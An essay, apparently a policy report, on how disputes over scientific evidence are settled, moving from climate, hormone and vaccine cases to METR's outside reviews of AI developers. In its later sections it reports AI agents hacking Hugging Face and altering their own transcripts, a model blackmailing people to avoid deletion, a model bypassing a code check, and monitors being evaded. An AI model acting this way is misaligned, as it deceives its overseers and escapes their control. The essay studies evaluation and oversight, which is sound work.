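In 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, formed a Climate Working Group of five scientists. The scientists "contradicted established research", according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025). The group sent its report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. The EPA then proposed to withdraw its "endangerment finding", the official conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and the basis for federal limits on emissions.

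The group had worked for months before the public knew it existed. In its legal complaint, the Environmental Defense Fund (2025) says that when a reporter asked one member about his role in early July, he called himself an "unpaid person who's available to them if they need it". The Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires the government to announce such committees, open their meetings and records to the public, and balance their members' viewpoints.

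The government first argued that the group had only exchanged facts and information, which would have exempted it from the Act. Judge William Young rejected this in September. The department dissolved the group and argued that there was nothing left to decide, and government lawyers later stopped contesting the claim, as E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reported. On 30 January 2026, Young ruled that the department had broken the law. According to Friedman, Young noted that the department did not deny failing to hold open meetings or balance the viewpoints.

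The plaintiffs won little beyond the ruling and the records. The Environmental Defense Fund (2026) had asked the judge to set aside the department's unlawful actions. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he declared that the Act applied and that releasing the records had remedied the plaintiffs' lack of information. He dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw "no persuasive evidence" that anyone outside the Energy Department had violated the Act.

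The panel had the trouble the list predicts, but its case also shows a weakness in the first test of credibility. If the plaintiffs are right that the administration based its proposal on the report, the deciding authority adopted the panel's work almost at once. Officials who choose advisers for sharing their views will naturally find the advice convincing. Adoption is stronger evidence of credibility when the authority did not pick the panel, or when the panel tells it something unwelcome.

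The lawsuit did not test whether the report was right about the climate. Most climate scientists would probably have objected to its conclusions even if the department had appointed the group openly. But an open process would have let critics respond to the report before the EPA used it, whereas the judge could only make the records public afterwards.

### Hormones in beef

The European Communities (EC), the trade body of what is now the European Union, banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against the ban in 1998, and the United States and Canada imposed trade sanctions. The EC carried out new risk assessments, issued a revised ban in 2003, and complained to the WTO when the sanctions continued. A WTO panel, which works much like a trial court, had to decide whether the new science justified the ban.

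The panel's search shows how hard it can be to find neutral experts. The panel collected 71 names from the parties and three international bodies, and 35 of those people sent details of their careers and possible conflicts of interest. All but one of the 35 drew an objection from at least one party. The panel chose six and consulted them individually rather than as a group because it wanted to hear minority views.

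Two of the six, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, had belonged to JECFA, an international committee that assesses food additives and drug residues. When JECFA evaluated three of the hormones in 1999, Boisseau chaired it and Boobis helped write the report. The EC mainly argued that JECFA's assessments were out of date or inadequate. The WTO panel nevertheless asked both men to judge the EC's assessment, and relied heavily on their answers. Boisseau answered 59 of the panel's 62 written questions and Boobis answered 45, while none of the other four answered more than 31.

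In *United States* (2008), the WTO's Appellate Body found this improper. It accepted that both men were highly qualified, but thought anyone in their position would tend to "favour or defend JECFA's approach". For example, when someone at a hearing asked whether there was enough evidence to assess five of the hormones, Boobis replied that he could speak for JECFA, and "in our view we had enough information to complete a risk assessment".

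The WTO panel had defended its choice by saying that scientists review each other's work all the time and change their minds when the evidence changes. It also said that JECFA works by consensus, so its reports were not the two men's own. The Appellate Body replied that people who join a consensus usually identify with it, especially if they led the discussion. It was less worried about Boobis's research funding from drug companies, because the EC had not shown that these companies had any connection with the hormones.

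A conflict-of-interest rule that covered only money would have missed the conflict that mattered, which was Boisseau and Boobis's ties to JECFA. The WTO panel could have safely consulted the two experts by asking them only to explain what JECFA had done and leaving others to judge the EC's criticism of it.

Besides the conflict, the Appellate Body had another reason to reverse the panel's findings against the ban. The panel had held that only a "critical mass" of new evidence could make the science behind an international standard insufficient, and the Appellate Body thought this threshold too high. The facts were so contested that it made no findings of its own, so more than three years after the panel began, nobody had ruled on whether the new ban was justified. In May 2009 the two sides made a deal instead, and the US trade representative's office announced a duty-free quota for beef from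 untreated cattle, starting at 20,000 tons a year and rising to 45,000 (USTR, 2009).

The panel had ample evidence and a duty to decide, but it failed partly because of its experts' ties, which fits the list of features. The case also supports setting the standard of proof at the start, a feature for which the evidence had looked weaker.

### Vaccines and autism

The US government runs a programme that compensates people injured by vaccines. Its special masters decide claims themselves, unlike those in patent cases. By 2009 more than 5,000 families had claimed that vaccines caused a child's autism or a similar disorder. Some blamed the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, and others thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative used in several childhood vaccines.

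The families' lawyers proposed much of the procedure, which became known as the Omnibus Autism Proceeding. Hastings (2009), in *Cedillo v. Secretary of Health and Human Services*, describes how it worked:

1. The lawyers collected evidence on general causation for all the families. Government agencies gave them about 218,000 pages of documents, and the court postponed the hearing several times at their request.
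2. They divided their case into theories and picked three test cases for each. One theory was that MMR and thimerosal together cause autism, and another was that thimerosal does so alone. They dropped a third, about MMR alone, because they had already presented the evidence for it.
3. Three special masters heard the general evidence, and each decided one test case per theory.
4. They analysed the evidence separately but published their first three decisions on the same day, so that appeal judges could compare them.

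The test cases did not bind the other families, who could leave the proceeding at any time and present their own evidence. A lawyer for one family told the Los Angeles Times that the first three cases were considered among the strongest (*No evidence of autism-vaccine link, court rules*).

Michelle Cedillo's hearing lasted three weeks in June 2007 and included 16 expert witnesses. Her parents' case depended on a Dublin laboratory, Unigenetics, which reported measles virus in tissue from her intestine. Dyk (2010), in *Cedillo v. Secretary of Health and Human Services*, notes that the laboratory was unaccredited and that its founders had set it up to support lawsuits against vaccine makers in Britain. Special Master George Hastings rejected its results mainly because the laboratory had not published the genetic sequences that would confirm them, other laboratories could not reproduce them,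 and another group had shown that its test could mistake human genetic material for the virus.

The government's conduct had faults. Four days before the hearing, it filed reports by Stephen Bustin, a molecular biologist who had inspected the Dublin laboratory's equipment and notebooks for the vaccine makers. The government had obtained the reports from a British court but had not asked for the notebooks, so the family's experts could not check what he had seen. Hastings said he would have reached the same conclusion without Bustin's evidence.

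All three special masters ruled against the families on 12 February 2009, and again in the three thimerosal cases on 12 March 2010. Judges upheld the first three decisions, and the Federal Circuit upheld the two that were appealed further. These appeals lend the decisions only limited support, because the Federal Circuit must accept a special master's factual finding if the evidence for it is "not wholly implausible". The six decisions are also not independent, since the same three people made them and heard much of the same evidence.

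The standard of proof is a better reason to trust the result. The families had to show only that a vaccine was more likely than not to have caused the autism, did not need published studies, and were entitled to the benefit of the doubt in close cases. Even so, Hastings found the evidence "overwhelmingly contrary" to their claims. The procedure did not always favour the government, either. Hastings had used a similar procedure in 1993 to find that the rubella vaccine can cause chronic joint disease in some circumstances, and most of the related claims were then resolved without individual hearings.

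The proceeding had the three best-supported features, except that the special masters could not commission research, but as with implants, enough studies already existed. The families did not choose the special masters, which is more evidence that a ruling can hold up even when the parties don't jointly choose who decides.

### The autism rulings since 2025

The losing families could not overturn the rulings, but the winning side later abandoned the conclusion. The defendant in every case was the secretary of health and human services, a post held in 2025 by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has long claimed that vaccines cause autism. On 19 November that year, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which is part of his department, changed its website. CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* reports that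 the old page said studies had shown no link, while the new one said that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". A department spokesperson told ABC News that the change reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science".

The new wording on the CDC page replaces the special masters' standard of proof, whether a link was more likely than not, with whether studies have excluded one. No number of studies can completely exclude a link. The wording also covers infant vaccines in general, whereas the special masters ruled only on MMR and thimerosal. The page also says that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link. That is hard to reconcile with the Cedillo case, in which the two sides filed 658 journal articles and textbook excerpts and the government's experts answered the families' evidence in detail.

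The website did not change the six decisions, but the secretary can make them matter less by adding injuries to the compensation programme's table through regulation. The programme presumes that a vaccine caused a listed injury if the injury appeared within a set time after vaccination. Families whose children met those conditions would not have to prove that a vaccine caused the injury, which the families in the test cases failed to prove.

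The special masters had to give reasons for their decisions, but this duty applied only within their cases. The CDC did not have to explain any disagreement with them. By contrast, when the FDA commissioner overruled the aspartame board, he explained where he thought it had gone wrong, so others could check his argument.

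## Who judges AI safety evidence now?

Nobody is required to hear both sides of a dispute about AI safety evidence, decide it, and give reasons, as the vaccine special masters were. The nearest thing is outside review, in which a developer lets an independent group read some of its internal evidence and publish an opinion. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, has done this under several sets of terms since 2025, and those terms affect how far readers can rely on its opinions.

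### Reviews of Anthropic's own reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that there was a very low risk of two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, taking harmful actions on their own that later contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave drafts to METR, which judged the argument for a claim the company had chosen.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. METR also asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions, and questioned staff in writing and in interviews, including about whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

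Anthropic decided what to cut from the public version of the report and asked METR to say publicly whether the cuts were reasonable. METR thought they were. The only group of cuts that mattered to METR's conclusions covered how much the models differed from each other and from an earlier model. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the missing information, and the final report at least told readers that METR had seen it.

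The process worked much like peer review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. METR agreed that the risk was low, but it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and the same methods would not have worked if the developer had tried to manipulate the review.

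In 2026 METR began publishing two reviews of a report, one of the original and one of the revised version, so readers could see what had changed. METR (2026) did this for a report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it worried that evaluation awareness had weakened Anthropic's alignment tests. METR was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but it is only available after a release.

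In May, METR (2026) published a harsher review of a report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR said the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to prove much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

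In court, a party whose evidence does not prove its claim normally loses, even if the judge suspects that the claim is true. METR, by contrast, could use other sources to fill the gap in Anthropic's evidence. It could also use evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs of faster research, and the survey questions with details of the follow-up.

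Reviewers' access did not increase steadily from one review to the next. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could redact or veto the review. It did neither, and METR made only small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. Even an unused veto matters, because readers would never hear about a review that a company had blocked.

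### Four companies at once

METR designed the next exercise itself. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026 it assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four.

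METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections.

Each company could also remove or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could leave without METR telling the public, so readers cannot know whether any company besides the four in the report started and dropped out. Searle, by contrast, could not have quietly left the aspartame hearing and kept its chance of selling the sweetener.

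METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the risk. Many careful writers would leave out such claims anyway, but an evaluator that needs the companies' goodwill for future evaluations has a reason to judge more claims irrelevant.

### Six days at OpenAI

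METR also investigated incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Its report on the Hugging Face break-in describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions from METR's earlier proposal for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour.

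OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the agents' use of message boards in May and the later stages of their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also didn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were adequate, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. These were among the questions the commentators disagreed about most, so even perfect answers to all seven would have left much of the public argument unresolved.

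METR planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits. At first it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this sample was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The extra time led to substantial revisions. For example, METR had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent.

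METR's team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers but could not question the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either. There was far too much text for people to read, so METR had another OpenAI model do most of the analysis, and warned that this model made errors the team did not catch for some time.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it let the report quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, while the private version quoted more than 100. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR edited the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR says it knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators again, and that this influenced some of its choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

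According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), METR's 91-page analysis and OpenAI's 37-page report came out on the same day. OpenAI wrote that the outside assessment had informed its analysis, but METR had not seen OpenAI's report in advance or checked its claims, so neither organization had to answer the other. A commenter on the LessWrong page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gets when investigating American plane crashes.

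### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started. The company was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic said evaluators needed expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the firm they evaluate.

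Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company could not veto their conclusions. However, it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

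Anthropic soon used its power to redact. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That subject is one of three on METR's list of what the public most needs to know. The study opens by explaining that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

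That is much better than an unmarked gap. But METR said that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders most need to see evidence for themselves when it is ambiguous, but here they had to trust METR's interpretation.

The main terms of these exercises were as follows:

| Exercise | Who chose the question | What METR saw | The company's control over publication |
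|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of Anthropic's reports, 2025–26 | Anthropic, by writing the report | The internal report, usually with extra evidence | Redactions, and a veto over at least one review |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | METR | Four companies' best internal models and answers to questions | Redactions and a silent exit, but no veto |
| Hugging Face investigation, July–August 2026 | Both, with dates set by OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files | Redactions |
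| Research speed-up at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | A subject on METR's own list | Extensive internal data | Redactions |

None of the terms that METR describes obliged a company to answer its findings.

### A disagreement that nobody decided

Anthropic and METR disagreed about how to describe AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up this research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less firm. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have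 been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

A tribunal could have ruled on this kind of question. The claim was narrow, the threshold was already written down, and both sides had read the same evidence. A judge would have had to decide what the threshold meant, as Johnson did with "communication links", and then whether the data met it. Instead, there are two published opinions. Anthropic can keep its own opinion, and readers who want to choose between the two cannot see most of the data.

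Outside review did achieve something, because without METR, nobody outside the company would have known that the private report expressed less certainty than the public one.

### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, tried to measure this. Its authors are Stephen Casper, who had earlier argued for rules that force evidence into the open, and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center. They collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and then narrowed down the contents:

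- The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.
- Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety policies.
- Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk.
- For 154 of the 179 (86%), the authors found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public.

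To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to describe it publicly and explicitly link it to the finding. Only 25 findings had a response that met these criteria.

Companies may have acted on more than 14% of the significant findings. A company may have fixed a problem without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, perhaps on its lawyers' advice. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the other 154, the true share would be 57%, but the study's figure would still be 14%. Companies also had little time to respond to reports from the summer of 2026. And if an evaluator reported a flaw privately and the company fixed it before anyone published, the flaw may not appear in the data.

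The definition also leaves out some useful answers. If a company published a detailed rebuttal showing that an evaluator had made a mistake, it would presumably not count as a response because it isn't a mitigation, although a court would expect a rebuttal from a party that disagreed. The changes Anthropic made to its risk reports after METR's criticism might not count either, because they corrected an argument rather than changing a model.

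The study shows that outsiders usually cannot check whether a published finding had any effect. It found limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways that others can attribute and verify. Governments did not make up for this, as policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal rules on access, response, repair and follow-up. The NTSB, for example, cannot order anyone to adopt its safety recommendations, but when it makes one to the US transport secretary, the law requires a written reply within 90 days, with reasons for any refusal. A similar rule for AI companies would have replaced most of the 154 blanks with either a fix or an explanation.

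### Who pays the checkers?

AI developers do most evaluations of their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, and found that the developers had done 68% themselves. They also funded some of the outside evaluators, which is why many people distrust outside evaluation.

METR is a complicated example. It says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access to models and free credits for running them. In the Hugging Face investigation, it used about $400,000 of credits to analyse OpenAI's own data, so the credits were more like an office lent to an auditor than a fee.

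METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that also hosts some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) thinks that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wishes.

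The last point is the hardest to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. The social ties are also a real concern, since the World Trade Organization's hormone case collapsed partly over experts' non-financial conflicts of interest. On the other hand, METR has publicly criticized Anthropic, saying that one report did not support its own conclusion and that the company might have crossed a warning threshold. But METR has also agreed every time that the overall risk was low. That agreement doesn't show whether METR is captured, since an honest reviewer would also agree if the risk was low.

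A company can pay for a check on itself without ruining the result. The parties to a lawsuit normally pay for special masters, and DuPont spent more than $20 million on research that linked its chemical to six diseases. DuPont could not choose the scientists alone, dismiss them, or stop them from publishing.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat also supports this. Industrial plants there used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Economists including Esther Duflo ran a two-year trial, published in 2013, in which some plants instead got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, with spot checks on the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most.

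A government could copy this by charging developers a levy and assigning the evaluators itself. The main obstacle is that random assignment requires a decent number of qualified evaluators, and measuring whether a model hides its intentions is much harder than sampling chimney smoke.

### What the law provides now

The European Union comes closest to a public procedure. Its AI Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts, who must have no ties to AI providers. A disputed danger could pass through these steps:

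1. The panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and sends the European Commission a "qualified alert" with its reasons.
2. The Commission can demand documents and test the model, with access to its source code if necessary. It can appoint outside experts to do the testing.
3. If the tests raise serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
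4. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. The Commission must state its grounds, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

A developer gets a form of hearing, a reasoned ruling and an appeal. The hearing is between the developer and the Commission, and the panel of scientists that raised the alarm is not a party to it. The Commission "may" act on an alert but does not have to. If it decides to do nothing, the panel cannot challenge that decision in court.

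California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how far they used outside evaluators, though they don't have to use any. They can redact trade secrets, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Keeping it could help in a later dispute because the evidence would still exist.

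The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A disputed claim therefore gets a hearing, a ruling and an appeal only if the attorney general decides to sue. Even then, the developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. That defence would almost certainly cover a claim like "not yet by a factor of 2" when the company's own best estimate was just under two.

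The US government has a procedure for deciding which frontier models companies can release, but almost no outsider knows what is in it. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information and received 132 pages of records, which revealed very little. Officials may be hearing companies' objections and giving careful reasons for their rulings, but outsiders cannot learn from those rulings or contest them.

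### Proposals for new judges

Connecticut is trying out licensed private verifiers, and a federal bill takes up the same idea. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark have promoted a version in which the government sets the goals and licenses private bodies to check whether developers meet them. Developers must hire one of these bodies but can choose which. Verifiers compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government can revoke the licence of any that does its job badly.

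Competition among verifiers could improve the science faster than an agency would. It could also reward leniency, as it did when banks chose the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A licence makes a verifier answerable to the government, but does not by itself let anyone contest a particular finding. A developer that fails needs somewhere to appeal, and so does a critic who thinks a developer should not have passed. Without appeals from critics, all the pressure on verifiers would be towards leniency.

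Congress has three larger proposals before it, none of them law as of early December 2026. Transformer, a news site about AI, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in other ways:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
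- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Government evaluators would solve the problem SE Gyges raised, because a company could not ask them to leave. Liability would bring disputes into ordinary courts, where an injured company could demand documents and question the developer's experts.

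A company could normally appeal a decision to block its model even if the bill did not mention appeals, because American law generally lets companies challenge an agency's final decisions in federal court. The agency would have to give reasons, but the judges would probably not examine the science closely. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that a court reviewing an agency's scientific predictions "must generally be at its most deferential". The regulator's own hearing would therefore matter more than the appeal. Outsiders would also find it harder to sue than developers would, because someone who objects to an approval must show that it is likely to harm them in particular, while a company can easily show that a ban on its model harms it.

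Some people have also discussed creating an industry standards body. Its value as a judge would depend on whether it had a disciplinary procedure as well as standards. FINRA, the industry body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision, has one. A broker accused of breaking its rules gets a hearing before a panel and a written decision, and can appeal inside FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and finally to a federal court. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so no single one can easily dominate it. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, and any body they set up would be judging its main funders.

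Another proposal is to create courts inside AI companies. Such a court could see everything without a subpoena and rule in days, before a model was released. The worry is that the company would appoint the judges and could abolish the court. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, is a partial precedent. Meta funds it through a separate trust, has promised to carry out its rulings on individual posts, and must respond publicly to its broader recommendations, though it can reject them. An internal AI court with similar terms would give employees a hearing and a ruling with reasons. Outsiders would benefit only if they could bring cases and read the rulings.

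### Taking safety claims to court

States have sued OpenAI over its statements about safety, which puts some of these questions before ordinary judges. Such lawsuits offer what voluntary review lacks. A state can demand internal documents, as the residents' lawyers did in the DuPont case, and the company cannot choose the questions or quietly withdraw. Both sides can cross-examine each other's experts, the judge must explain important rulings, and the loser can appeal.

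But in a case about misleading statements, a court usually decides whether the company's words would deceive an ordinary person, not whether its model is safe. A state could win because OpenAI claimed more than its tests showed, even if the model was safe, or lose because the company's statements were too vague, even if the model was dangerous. Developers might reasonably decide to say less, which would leave evaluators and the public with fewer claims to test. Many such cases also settle with the company admitting nothing, so the state may get money and promises without any court deciding what the evidence showed.

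## Could any of these designs settle a dispute over AI safety evidence?

The Oregon advisers on breast implants took four months, and the national panel took three years. AI developers replace their models faster than that. METR's *Updates* page lists a review of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic released Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 in between, so that product line had four new models in about six months. At that pace, Anthropic would release two or three more in the four months Oregon's advisers took, and about two dozen in the national panel's three years.

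A late ruling can still be useful because customers keep using older models and developers reuse those models' training methods. How much the delay matters depends on the kind of claim.

| Claim | What a panel could decide | Earlier design that fits best | How long the ruling stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | That it can, or that a stated effort failed to make it | Court-appointed experts who run their own tests | "Can" lasts as long as people use the model; "could not" lasts until someone finds a better method |
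| How it tends to behave | How often it does something under stated conditions | A panel that can produce data, like the C8 one | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model |
| Whether safeguards suffice | Whether a named safeguard stops a named attack | Opposing experts, with a neutral panel to judge | Weeks or months |
| What happened in an incident | Most of it, if the records survive | A special master | Indefinitely |
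| What future systems will do | Only the parts that fall due soon | Mazur's referee, with lists of agreed and disputed points | Until the date in the question |

### Claims about existing models

Nobody can quite prove that a model is unable to do something, so a panel should rule on a narrower claim, such as that a skilled team with full access tried for four weeks and failed to make the model do it. The finding has to include the team's effort, because this varies so much. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that some outside evaluators get more than 20 business days and others get less than a week. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators also need a version of the model without its usual refusals, since the safeguards on a public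 product can hide what the model can do.

Claims about behaviour need experiments, because the same act can have different causes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating AI incidents, calls a harmful act misalignment if the system knew it was going against its user's wishes, and a mistake if it did not. The essay lists ten alarming results that turned out to have milder explanations. In 86% of runs of one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed an instruction telling the model to think about what the situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

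The essay also shows how a panel could test explanations of a model's behavior. The model Kimi K2 Thinking had a small coding job, but a check blocked it from saving its work because of a long list of old errors. In 13% of runs, it bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. It never tried to hide what it had done, which it might have done if it knew that its user would object. This second result is weaker evidence because the model may have noticed that it was in a test.

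A panel can check whether a particular safeguard works, though whether safeguards suffice is partly a policy question. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. A panel could also test a safeguard by replaying past incidents. When Anthropic did this with three of its own incidents, a filter from one of its products would have blocked 66% of the model's actions in one, 55% in another and only 7% in the third. A different monitor flagged about 50% of one model's actions when the monitor couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. These findings are precise but should go out of date quickly, because a developer that learns of a weakness ought to fix it.

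### Incidents leave logs, if someone keeps them

A special master could decide most disputes about what happened in an incident, but would have to secure the evidence first. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and had made small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts METR checked. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* pointed out that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved after the attack, which ruled out reruns.

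Even counting incidents takes work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. Staff gathering material for METR later found a set of relevant transcripts that the company had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The first order in any hearing should therefore be to preserve the model, the complete logs and a copy of the files the model was working on.

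METR's own proposal for such investigations would let outsiders run the models, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. A special master could similarly issue the chronology first and the findings on causes later.

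### Why eleven sceptics and eleven worriers could not agree

A panel could find out why informed people disagree about what AI will have done by 2100, and which nearer events would change their minds, even though it cannot establish the answer today. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an attempt to do this in April and May 2023. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together on research that might settle the matter.

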